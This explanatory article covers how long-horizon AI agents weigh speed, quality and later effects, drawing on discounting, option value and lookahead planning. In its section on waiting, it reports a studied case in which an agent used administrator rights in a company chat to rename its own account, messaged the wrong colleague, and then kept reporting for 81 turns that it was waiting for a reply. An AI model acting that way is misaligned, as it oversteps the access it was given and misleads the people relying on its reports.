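# How AI Agents Choose Actions over Hours or Days: Speed, Quality and Later Effects

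## What is an agent choosing when it works for hours or days?

An AI agent is a model, today usually a large language model, that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A chatbot makes one such choice when it answers a question, while an agent that rebuilds a piece of software makes hundreds or thousands. A choice that looks sensible on the first day can turn out badly on the third. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) counts handling such delayed consequences among the defining problems of long-running agents. Most of the terms used to describe these choices come from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

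### The agent loop

Language-model agents work in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user. If it produces a tool call, the program runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which may report that the work is done or ask a question. Control then returns to the user.

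The harness is the program around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it in *Agent Harness Design* (2026) as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that turn a model into a working agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use "agent" to mean the model and harness together. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, use it only for the part that decides which action comes next. Under this definition, the harness runs the control loop, executes tools, stores notes and handles retries. The narrower sense suits questions about choice, but the agent and harness are hard to separate in practice. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

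The harness also determines what information the model has when it chooses an action. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the information in the prompt. The prompt's maximum length is called the context window, and engineers measure it in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands back control, enough to fill the window. Bolin explains that when the record passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter list of items. On the second day of a job, an agent may therefore be choosing actions based on a summary of the first day.

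### The actions open at each step

In an invented example, a company tells an agent on Monday at nine to move its billing system from an old server to a new one by Wednesday at five. At each step, the agent can take one of roughly seven kinds of action.

| Kind of action | In the invented billing move |
|---|---|
| Do work | Copy the customer table to the new server |
| Gather information | Read how the old system rounds tax |
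| Check earlier work | Compare last month's invoices from both systems |
| Delegate | Start a second agent to convert the invoice templates |
| Wait | Pause until the nightly payment run ends |
| Ask a person | Ask the finance team which of two addresses is current |
| Stop | Report that the move is complete, or that it will miss the deadline |

Delegation and checking can go together. For coding runs of several hours, Anthropic built a system of three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator.

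Waiting is also a choice, and agents make it often. In *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which tested agents on 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim across several applications, waiting made up 13.9% of all actions. Some waiting is sensible, since pages take time to load, but Wang and colleagues describe a case that was not. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

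Checking and asking take up a smaller share of agents' work. In *OSWorld 2.0*, verification made up 9.8% of the agents' activity, and recovering from and repairing mistakes made up less than 7% of each model's effort. The agents also tended to guess when asking the user would have settled the matter. The tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have since had successors, so the exact shares may have changed.

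In the billing system example, the import fails on Monday afternoon because 300 customer numbers occur twice. The agent could spend five minutes reading ten of the duplicate pairs to see why they occur. Instead, it deletes the second copy of each with one command, and the import runs after a two-minute delay. But some of the duplicates were customers with two subscriptions. Nothing looks wrong until Wednesday, when invoices go out with charges missing. By then the agent has built the payment schedule and the financial reports on the shortened table and must redo both.

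The agent faces a different choice on Monday evening. It can spend an hour running last month's invoices through both systems and comparing the totals. If the totals agree, it has an hour less for other work and nothing new to deliver. If they disagree, it has found the error before anything else depends on it.

Real agents make choices of the first sort even after seeing the warning. One agent in *OSWorld 2.0* noticed that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, then filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio files for a mixing job.

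### Three ways to measure how long a task is

People measure the length of an agent's work by number of actions, wall-clock time or human working time, and work that is long by one measure can be short by another.

In the Alex Turner run, the agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but changed only the name of an account and the inbox of the wrong colleague outside itself. Wang and colleagues argue that these two changes are what matter in the run, so they list outside changes as a separate measure.

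Another weakness of a raw action count is that it depends partly on the harness. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 made about 190 tool calls per task when it could issue only one at a time, but 482, in 103 steps, when the harness let it issue several at once. Mistakes also inflate the count. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task that needs twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long log is often a sign of trouble. For this reason, Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, regardless of who attempts it. The word "sequential" matters because work that can be done in parallel does not lengthen the horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a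 one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work could easily be split among many people.

The company with the Wednesday deadline cares about wall-clock time, which depends on the speed of the model and its tools as well as on the task. In its coding product, Anthropic measures this time from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and cautions that it is an imperfect proxy for autonomy. For people as well, more steps don't always take more time. On the computer tasks in *OS-Omni* (2026), human users needed about 46 steps and 207 seconds on Android, but 89 steps and 165 seconds on macOS.

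Human working time is how long a skilled person would need for the same job. Most headline claims use this unit. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's November 2026 claim that agents complete 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours. METR's well-known "time horizon" uses the same unit, and METR (2026) has had to explain that it is not how long an AI can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Human time therefore measures a task's difficulty, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) also stress in *AgentTime*, and is a poor guide to when an agent will finish.

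No threshold on any of these scales makes a task "long" in general. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes, for example, that agents that control a body may break down after a few sequential actions, while web agents can remain robust after a similar number. Instead of setting a threshold, Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of its state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. The billing move meets this definition however few commands it takes.

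### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

"Long-horizon" is also easy to confuse with "long-context" and "long-term memory". Chen and colleagues distinguish the terms by whether they describe the task, the model or the whole system. A long-horizon task needs many dependent actions, a long-context model can attend to many tokens at once, and a system with long-term memory keeps information from one step or session available in a later one.

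Any of these can occur without the others. An agent with a small context window can work through the billing move if its harness summarises earlier work along the way, though the summaries may leave out a detail needed on Wednesday. A model with a very large context window has no long-term memory if it keeps nothing between sessions. An assistant that remembers a user's favourite airline between short chats has long-term memory, even if it never works on a long task.

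The same survey separates an episode from a session. An episode, or run, is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time limit. A session is a continuous period of interaction with the agent. If the company closes the chat on Monday night and resumes on Tuesday with the agent's notes intact, the run spans two sessions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system built on a related distinction, between the context window and a log of everything that has happened. The log is stored outside the window, and the harness can fetch any part of it later. The stated reason is that it is hard to know in advance which tokens future steps will need.

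*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares the length of a job with three more intervals: how long one software process runs, how long the responsible person goes between checks, and how long the components run before one fails. When all three are much shorter than the job, the agent has to keep working through restarts and component failures, mostly with nobody watching.

### Policy, return and value

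Reinforcement learning has three terms for what goes on in the loop. A **policy** is the rule by which an agent maps what it knows to an action. With $h$ for the history the agent has in front of it and $a$ for an action,

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \text{the probability of choosing } a \text{ given } h.$$

A language-model agent's training and the text in its prompt together determine this probability, so two agents with the same model but different notes in their prompts can behave quite differently.

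The **return** is the total reward from a given moment $t$ to the end of the run at $T$:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_T.$$

Many treatments multiply a later reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. In long tasks the only reward often comes at the end, say 1 if billing works on Wednesday and 0 if it does not. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of several hundred actions led to that 1.

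The **value** of an action is the return to expect if the agent takes it now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid h, a\,].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen next. If the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, value is the chance of success.

For the Monday evening check, suppose that every hour of work has a reward of −1 and that the chance of an error in the conversion is one in five. An error takes one hour to fix on Monday and ten on Wednesday, and the check always finds it. Checking then has a value of −1 − 0.2 × 1 = −1.2, and skipping the check has a value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so the agent should check. If the chance of an error is only one in twenty, checking has a value of −1.05 and skipping has a value of −0.5, so the agent should use the hour for other work. The two choices have equal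 value when the chance of an error is one in nine. Most of the difficulty is in estimating these numbers, which the agent does not know.

The phrase "follows its policy afterwards" matters in that definition because a check has value only if the agent acts on what it finds. In the Alex Turner run, the agent kept waiting even though two observations contained evidence of the mistake, so checking the chat again would have had no value under that policy.

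### Two trade-offs

Deleting the duplicates was both hasty and short-sighted. These two faults involve different trade-offs, though they are easy to confuse.

The trade-off between speed and quality is about the time, tokens and money the agent uses to think, read and check before it commits to a decision. More effort usually improves the decision, up to a point, but it also uses up the time before the deadline, and the world may change in the meantime. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, deliver a new email halfway through that changes what the agent should do. The trade-off between near and distant effects is about which consequences the agent counts when it compares its options, so an agent can deliberate at length and still count only what happens today.

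Suppose the billing agent spends two hours comparing five ways to silence an error message and judges each by whether Monday's test passes. The choice is slow and fairly careful, but it ignores what happens on Wednesday. By contrast, deciding to make a full copy of the old database before changing anything takes seconds and keeps almost every later mistake repairable. The agent can make this decision quickly because the thinking was done earlier, in training or by whoever wrote its instructions.

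Chen and colleagues compared agents that planned a whole task first, replanning only when necessary, with agents that reasoned afresh before each action. The whole-task planners were as accurate as the others and used a half to a third of the tokens, so looking further ahead need not require more computation. The tasks were well-defined and involved calling tools on data, and it remains unclear how often the result holds elsewhere. A plan made at the start works only while the environment stays predictable. In the billing example, new customers keep signing up on the old server until Wednesday, so a plan that copies the customer table once, on Monday, will miss everyone who signs up after the copy.

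## How should later effects be weighed against immediate ones?

An agent needs a rule for combining effects that occur at different times, such as an hour saved on Monday and ten hours lost on Wednesday. The three main rules in reinforcement learning are to sum all rewards up to a deadline, to sum them with less weight on later ones, or to take the average reward per step. These rules can favour different actions even when the forecasts are identical.

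### Three ways to add up later effects

The undiscounted return is the sum of rewards up to a deadline. It suits a job with a known end, such as the billing move, because an hour lost on Wednesday lowers the return as much as an hour lost on Monday. But it leaves out everything after the deadline, so an agent that follows it has no reason to leave scripts that someone can still use on Thursday, unless the reward for the job includes that.

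The discounted return needs no end date. With γ for the discount factor, it is

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but they count less the further away they are. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 37% of its full weight, and one 500 steps away has less than 1%.

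Discounting suits open-ended work that could stop at any time. If the work continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise ends, the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted return. So γ = 0.95 describes work with a one-in-twenty chance of ending after each step.

Discounting works badly for a long task with a single reward at the end. Suppose a careful method takes 500 actions, always succeeds and earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, it is worth about 0.007 at the start. A shortcut that takes 50 actions and succeeds 2% of the time is worth about 0.012, so discounting favors the shortcut. The weights also depend on what counts as a step. If a harness lets the model issue several tool calls at once, the task takes fewer steps and the final reward gains weight, even if it arrives at the same time. Discounting by the hour avoids this dependence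 on the number of steps.

Average reward is the total reward divided by the number of steps, as that number grows without limit:

$$\bar{r} = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,]$$

Maximising average reward suits a service with no planned end, such as answering support requests, where the quality of an ordinary day matters most. But it ignores one-off losses of any size, because they don't change the long-run average. An agent using it would therefore spend a year building a tool that saves one minute a day.

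### Patch or rebuild

Suppose an agent has to fix a faulty part of a program that people will keep changing. A patch takes 1 hour and a rebuild takes 5, but each later change takes half an hour longer after the patch than after the rebuild. The rebuild takes 4 more hours now and saves half an hour per change, so if later hours count as much as immediate ones, both options take the same total time at 8 changes.

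Now suppose that the changes never end, that each change is one step and that the first change counts in full. The patch's extra cost is then

$$0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}.$$

| How the agent counts later changes | Extra cost of later changes after the patch | Extra cost of the rebuild now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five changes, no discounting | 2.5 hours | 4 hours | Patch |
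| Eight changes, no discounting | 4 hours | 4 hours | Equal |
| Endless changes, γ = 0.8 | 2.5 hours | 4 hours | Patch |
| Endless changes, γ = 0.875 | 4 hours | 4 hours | Equal |
| Endless changes, γ = 0.95 | 10 hours | 4 hours | Rebuild |
| Endless changes, average per change | 0.5 hours | 0 hours | Rebuild |

The effective horizon at γ = 0.875 is eight changes, the same as the break-even point without discounting. The decision therefore depends mostly on how many changes the program will go through before someone retires it. The agent can ask about this number or estimate it from the program's history.

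The better choice also depends on whether the extra half hour per change stays constant. If it does, the patch adds a discounted total of 3.3 hours at γ = 0.85, so the patch is better. If the extra time grows by 5% with each change, the total rises to 4.7 hours and the rebuild is better.

### Planning ahead with a poor model of the world

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that when an agent has learned its model of the world from limited data, it can make better decisions by planning over a shorter horizon, even if it could compute a longer one. The model estimates what follows each action and how much reward the action brings.

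The discount factor people use to judge a decision can differ from the one the agent uses to make it. The evaluation discount factor, γ<sub>eval</sub>, is part of the task and determines how good the outcome is. The planning discount factor, γ, is a setting in the agent's planning algorithm, and a designer can set it lower. So even when Wednesday's results count fully, an agent can do better by planning only as far as Monday night.

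The reason is overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in a small sample for real ones. At γ = 0, the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its predictions about later situations don't affect its choice. As γ rises, the choice depends more on those predictions. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for fixed rewards, the set of policies that could be best under some model of the world never shrinks as γ rises. It grows from a single policy at γ = 0, if there are no ties, to almost all possible policies as γ approaches 1. With little data and many policies to choose from, the one that looks best may do so only because of errors in the data.

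They also prove an upper bound on the loss, meaning how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The left term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ<sub>eval</sub>. The right term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The total is usually smallest at an intermediate γ, and more data makes the best horizon longer.

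To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions, and set γ<sub>eval</sub> to 0.99. They estimated a model of each world from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions. They then computed the best policy for the estimated model at various values of γ and scored it in the true world. On average, the best γ was far below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose with more data.

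An intermediate planning depth also earned the most reward in RockSample, a standard test problem, where the planner sampled possible futures instead of learning from past data. The best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The formula is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ<sub>eval</sub> = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the left term alone allows a loss of 90 times the largest reward, while the most any policy could earn is 100 times that reward. The random worlds also differ from a billing move. Each action in them could lead to any of five of the ten situations, so the effects of an early choice fade quickly. In a billing move, a deleted table stays deleted, so failing to plan far enough ahead does much more harm.

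Later work supports the general pattern but casts doubt on a single best horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon for each situation based on how much error the model accumulates around it, and reports more efficient learning. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a planner that uses a learned model and found that planning further ahead was not always better, because prediction errors compound and computing time grows. The planner observes the real world again after every step, so it needs accurate predictions only about 3 to 12 steps ahead.

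Accuracy one step ahead can be a poor guide to accuracy over a whole plan. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the version of a model with the lowest one-step error was the worst of three for long plans. The test covered only one task, and the versions also differed in how much history they could use, which may explain the result.

Even with perfect predictions, there may be a point beyond which looking further ahead cannot change the present decision. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, calls a planning period a forecast horizon if prices after it cannot change the best decision now. Similarly, an agent choosing between the patch and the rebuild, if it does not discount later effects, could stop counting changes once it is sure there will be more than eight.

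Language-model agents rarely keep a table of situations and probabilities, so these results apply to them only by analogy. Distance in time is also only a rough guide to what they can predict. On Monday the billing agent cannot know which error message it will see on Tuesday afternoon, so a detailed plan for that hour is of little use. But it can easily predict that a table deleted without a backup will still be missing on Wednesday.

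### Actions that an agent cannot undo

Some actions, such as paying a supplier or deleting the only copy of a file, permanently remove options. Waiting keeps those options open, which has a value that a simple comparison of expected results leaves out. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that if developing wild land is irreversible and people may later learn what preserving it is worth, the case for postponing is stronger than today's expected values suggest. This holds even if the people deciding are not averse to risk.

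The OECD defines quasi-option value, an economic term shortened here to option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when the commitment can't be undone, its outcome is uncertain and waiting offers a chance to learn more.

Suppose an irreversible action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 12 otherwise. Acting now is worth

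$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2,$$

so an agent that only compares acting with never acting should act. But if a day's delay costs 1 and reveals which case holds, the agent can act only in the good case. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5.$$

The agent should be willing to give up as much as 4.8 to get the information, since that is the expected loss it avoids. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value is distinct from the value of information and cannot exceed it when the choice is all or nothing.

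The result changes if the agent can undo the action. Suppose it could reverse the bad case before the loss of 12 occurs, losing only 2. Acting now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, slightly more than waiting, so the agent should go ahead. A full copy of the old database makes many later delays unnecessary because it lets the agent undo its changes.

For waiting to be worthwhile, it also has to bring information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge about the consequences would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. If the agent can learn only by acting, it loses 1 by waiting a day and learns nothing. A small trial, such as sending ten invoices before sending ten thousand, may then be better than either waiting or acting in full.

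Option value is also linked to discounting. According to *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), accounting for such values is equivalent, under certain conditions, to using a lower discount rate for future benefits, which corresponds to a γ closer to 1. A rule that makes an agent hesitate before irreversible steps may therefore have some of the same effects as a longer horizon.

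### Asking a person

Asking a person is a way of waiting for information. It delays the work and takes the person's time, but the agent can lose less time by doing reversible work until the answer comes. As with the three conditions for option value, a question is worth asking when the next step is hard to undo, the agent is unsure about it, and the person is likely to know. The billing agent should ask before it sends corrected invoices to 10,000 customers, but not when it names a temporary folder.

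The answer need not be perfect. In the numerical example, suppose that asking costs 1 and that the person gives the right answer 80% of the time in both the good and the bad case. Asking and following the answer is worth

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 12 - 1 = 2.84,$$

which is still more than the 1.2 from acting at once. Asking stops being worthwhile when the person is right less than about 65% of the time.

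Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before an action in 11%.

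Asking more often on harder tasks fits the theory if those tasks involve more uncertainty. But the figures do not show whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic notes that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features may have prompted others.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. When Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made through its API, 0.8% seemed irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). At that rate, a run of 500 calls would still contain four on average. The rate probably varies greatly between tasks, and about half of the calls came from software engineering, where old versions are often easy to restore.

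The 0.8% figure also comes from classifying each call in isolation. Deleting 300 duplicate customer records is easy to reverse in the first minute if a copy exists, but much harder after two days of work on the shortened table. So the figure may understate how often agents take actions that become hard to reverse. But some of the calls may have come from simulations, where nothing irreversible happened.

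People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. Approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks, so the agent's decision about when to ask matters more.

### What takes the place of a discount factor

Deployed language-model agents seldom use an explicit discount factor, because the agent loop usually doesn't assign rewards to individual steps. Developers may use one in training, but the deployed agent doesn't apply it. How the agent weighs later effects depends mainly on its instructions and training.

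Instructions can set the time horizon. "Fix this before the demonstration in an hour" favours a patch, while "our team will maintain this for three years" favours a rebuild. Models can follow such guidance at least in simple choices. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum later, and one version of the prompt stated the annual interest rate to apply. Every model tested on this version chose correctly at least 90% of the time, even though the sums were close to break-even. Vaguer guidance can also work. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that future-oriented prompts led two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, to choose later rewards.

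Developers may also add a length penalty in training, which subtracts a little reward for each token or action. This discourages extra effort but does not shrink later rewards. With a penalty of 0.001 per action and a reward of 1 for success, a check that takes 20 actions is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. This holds whether the error it catches would have appeared an hour or a week later, as long as the error affects the final reward.

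The length of training episodes sets a harder limit, because effects that appear after an episode ends earn no reward. Suppose each episode contains a repair and one later change. Compared with making the later change alone, the patch adds 1.5 hours and the rebuild adds 5, so training favours the patch even with γ = 1. An agent trained this way may still choose rebuilds, because it has also learned from human writing about good engineering.

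### Time preferences measured in language models

Several studies have tried to measure how models weigh the future by offering them smaller amounts of money sooner or larger amounts later. Many of them fit a hyperbolic curve, as *LLM economicus?* (2024) does:

$$U(x,d) = \frac{x}{1+kd},$$

where $x$ is the amount, $d$ the delay and $k$ the discount rate. A higher $k$ means less patience. Unlike a constant discount factor, this curve can reverse a preference as time passes. With $k$ = 0.013 per day, 50 dollars today is better than 60 dollars in a month. If both payments are a year further away, the 60 dollars is better. An agent that valued its work in this way might plan a check for Monday evening and then skip it when Monday evening came.

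Measured patience varies with the model and the test. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found notably high discount rates, meaning impatience, in early GPT models. More recent results mostly show patience. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with survey data from 53 countries and found that the models were towards the patient end. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured discount rates ($k$) below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the roughly 0.013 for people. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made a small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

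These numbers may not describe a stable preference. *EconEvals* found that nearly all of its 16 models chose fairly consistently, and that newer models tended to be more consistent. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not respond to delay and reward in the orderly way that discounting predicts. Four of the seven models in *Artificial Finance* had discount factors above 1, which would mean they preferred to receive the same sum later. The studies used different models, sums and prompts, so it is unclear whether the inconsistency comes from the models or the tests.

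Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a test closer to an agent's work. They offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and stated a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, largely because of the order in which the options appeared. Only leading commercial models, including Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, and the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. Models that chose wrongly failed to apply the deadline, an error that no discount rate describes.

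Several of these causes can affect an agent's behaviour at once. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play games of up to five rounds. Players gave something up now, by contributing to a shared fund or sparing a shared resource, for a possible benefit later. The statistical model used to analyse their choices includes a discount factor and, separately, the probability that a player looks only one step ahead. A player who contributes little may discount the future, fail to look ahead or care little about others, and the choices alone may not fully separate these explanations.

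Abels and colleagues also gave the models standard questionnaires about their concern for other people and the environment, but the answers did not consistently predict how the models played. The questionnaires did not cover time preference, but the result is a reason to be cautious about predicting a model's actions from its answers to questions about money, too. A model that chooses 110 dollars next month over 100 today may still delete the duplicate customers on Monday without accounting for what Wednesday's invoices will need.

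## Does looking ahead help an agent avoid bad early choices?

Before the billing agent deletes the duplicate customers on Monday, it could simulate how the deletion would affect Wednesday's invoices. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents need this kind of simulation, called lookahead, and that better step-by-step reasoning cannot replace it.

In their account, a language model that reasons before each action still follows a greedy policy, which means that it takes whatever looks best at the current step. With $\hat{u}(s,a)$ for the score the model gives to action $a$ in situation $s$,

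$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{u}(s,a).$$

An agent might score an action by how plausible it seems as a next move. More careful reasoning can improve that judgement, but on this view the judgement still leaves out what happens after the action.

### A tree in which greedy choice fails

Beam search is a common way to widen a greedy search. It keeps several partial plans, extends each by one action, and drops all but the few with the highest total score so far. Lookahead instead simulates what would follow each action and counts the later rewards before choosing an action.

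Suppose the billing import has just failed and the agent has three options. In this invented tree, the first number on each branch is the reward for the action itself, and the second is the reward for what follows.

```
Import fails
├─ +3  Delete the second copies ── −9  Charges go missing ──── total −6
├─ +2  Skip the failing rows ───── −7  Customers go missing ── total −5
└─  0  Read ten duplicate pairs ── +4  Correct repair ──────── total +4
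```

Greedy choice takes the +3 and ends at −6. A beam search that keeps two plans keeps deleting and skipping, and drops reading before it reaches the +4. It then picks the better remaining plan and ends at −5. Lookahead compares all three outcomes, −6, −5 and +4, so the agent reads the pairs. A beam of three would also have kept reading here, but would have dropped it if there were one more shortcut that looked better than reading early on.

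Wang, Wu and colleagues prove three propositions about situations like this:

- Greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If a score ranks one action above another, there is an environment in which greedy choice earns nothing while the best plan earns any amount one cares to name. The proof needs only two steps, with the whole reward placed behind the lower-scoring action.
- A wider beam does not cure this. For a beam that keeps $B$ plans, the proof adds $B+1$ decoys that all score higher than the one good action, and the beam drops the good action at once.
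- One step of true lookahead can cure it. In the two-step environment, an agent that counts the reward for an action and the reward for the step after it finds the best plan.

Lookahead that stops too early has the same weakness as greedy choice. If an agent counts only the next $k$ rewards in a run of $H$ steps, there are environments in which it loses at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor,$$

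where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. With 500 steps and $k$ = 3, that is 124 times the largest reward. The proof places each reward just beyond the point where the simulation ends. In the billing move, the missing charges appear two days and perhaps hundreds of commands after the deletion, so simulating three commands would not reveal them. A coarser prediction, such as "these subscriptions will be missing from the invoices", covers the same two days in one step.

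These are all worst-case results. The proofs use environments designed to make the method fail, so they show that greedy choice has no performance guarantee. They don't show how often ordinary tasks contain such traps.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested agents in practice by having them answer questions using knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the birthplace. The questions came from three existing collections. Most in WebQSP need one or two links, those in CWQ typically need two to four, and GrailQA has more complex combinations. The agent always worked in a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

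In the main diagnosis, the researchers changed only how the agent chose its next link, keeping the model (LLaMA 3.1 8B), agent framework and scoring signal fixed. Accuracy with greedy selection fell quickly as questions needed more links. Beam search helped a little, and accuracy fell more slowly with two-step lookahead.

The researchers also looked for traps at the first step, meaning links that had one of the highest immediate scores but cut off the answer or made the path to it much longer. Every question had at least one safe first link. The table gives the results across all three collections, including those for FLARE, the researchers' own planning method.

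| What was measured | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after a first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The trap rates overstate the everyday problem because the researchers selected traps with the same score that the greedy agent maximises, which raises that agent's rate. The recovery rates depend less on this choice, though they compare errors made at different points in a run. Even with FLARE, about seven in ten runs that went wrong did not recover. The step numbers for WebQSP are also hard to interpret, because FLARE's first error came at step 3.2 on average, although most questions need only one or two links.

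In another test, the researchers forced the agent's first action. All the methods performed equally well after a correct first action and failed after a trap, though the researchers describe these results only in words. The failures are unsurprising, since a trap can make the answer impossible to reach. The equal performance after a correct start suggests that the first choice accounted for nearly all of the difference between the methods. That is plausible for questions with a few links, but a run of several hundred actions has many more points where an agent can commit itself too early.

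The researchers then read 50 failed runs for each method and collection. Short-sighted early choices were the main cause of failure for greedy choice and beam search. They were least common with FLARE, whose failures more often came from going in circles or stopping too soon.

### How FLARE chooses an action

FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. For each action the agent takes, it goes through five steps:

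1. The language model proposes up to eight possible actions.
2. FLARE simulates a future up to three actions long, starting with one of the proposals. It does this 16 times, adding new branches to the tree as it goes.
3. The language model scores each simulated future as a whole by comparing it with others. If a new future closely resembles an earlier one, FLARE reuses the earlier score.
4. FLARE passes each score back to every action along that future. The value of an action is the average score of all the simulations that went through it.
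5. The agent carries out only the action with the highest value, sees the real result, and plans again from the new situation.

In the second step, FLARE has to divide its simulations between actions that look good and actions it has barely tried. It follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average score so far, $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the situation, $N(s,a)$ is the number that took this action, and $c$ is 1.4. Suppose eight of ten simulations began by deleting the duplicates and averaged 0.6, while two began by reading them and averaged 0.5. The formula gives 1.31 for deleting and 1.73 for reading, so the next simulation starts with reading. If the simulations ended there, the agent would delete, because the final choice uses only the averages.

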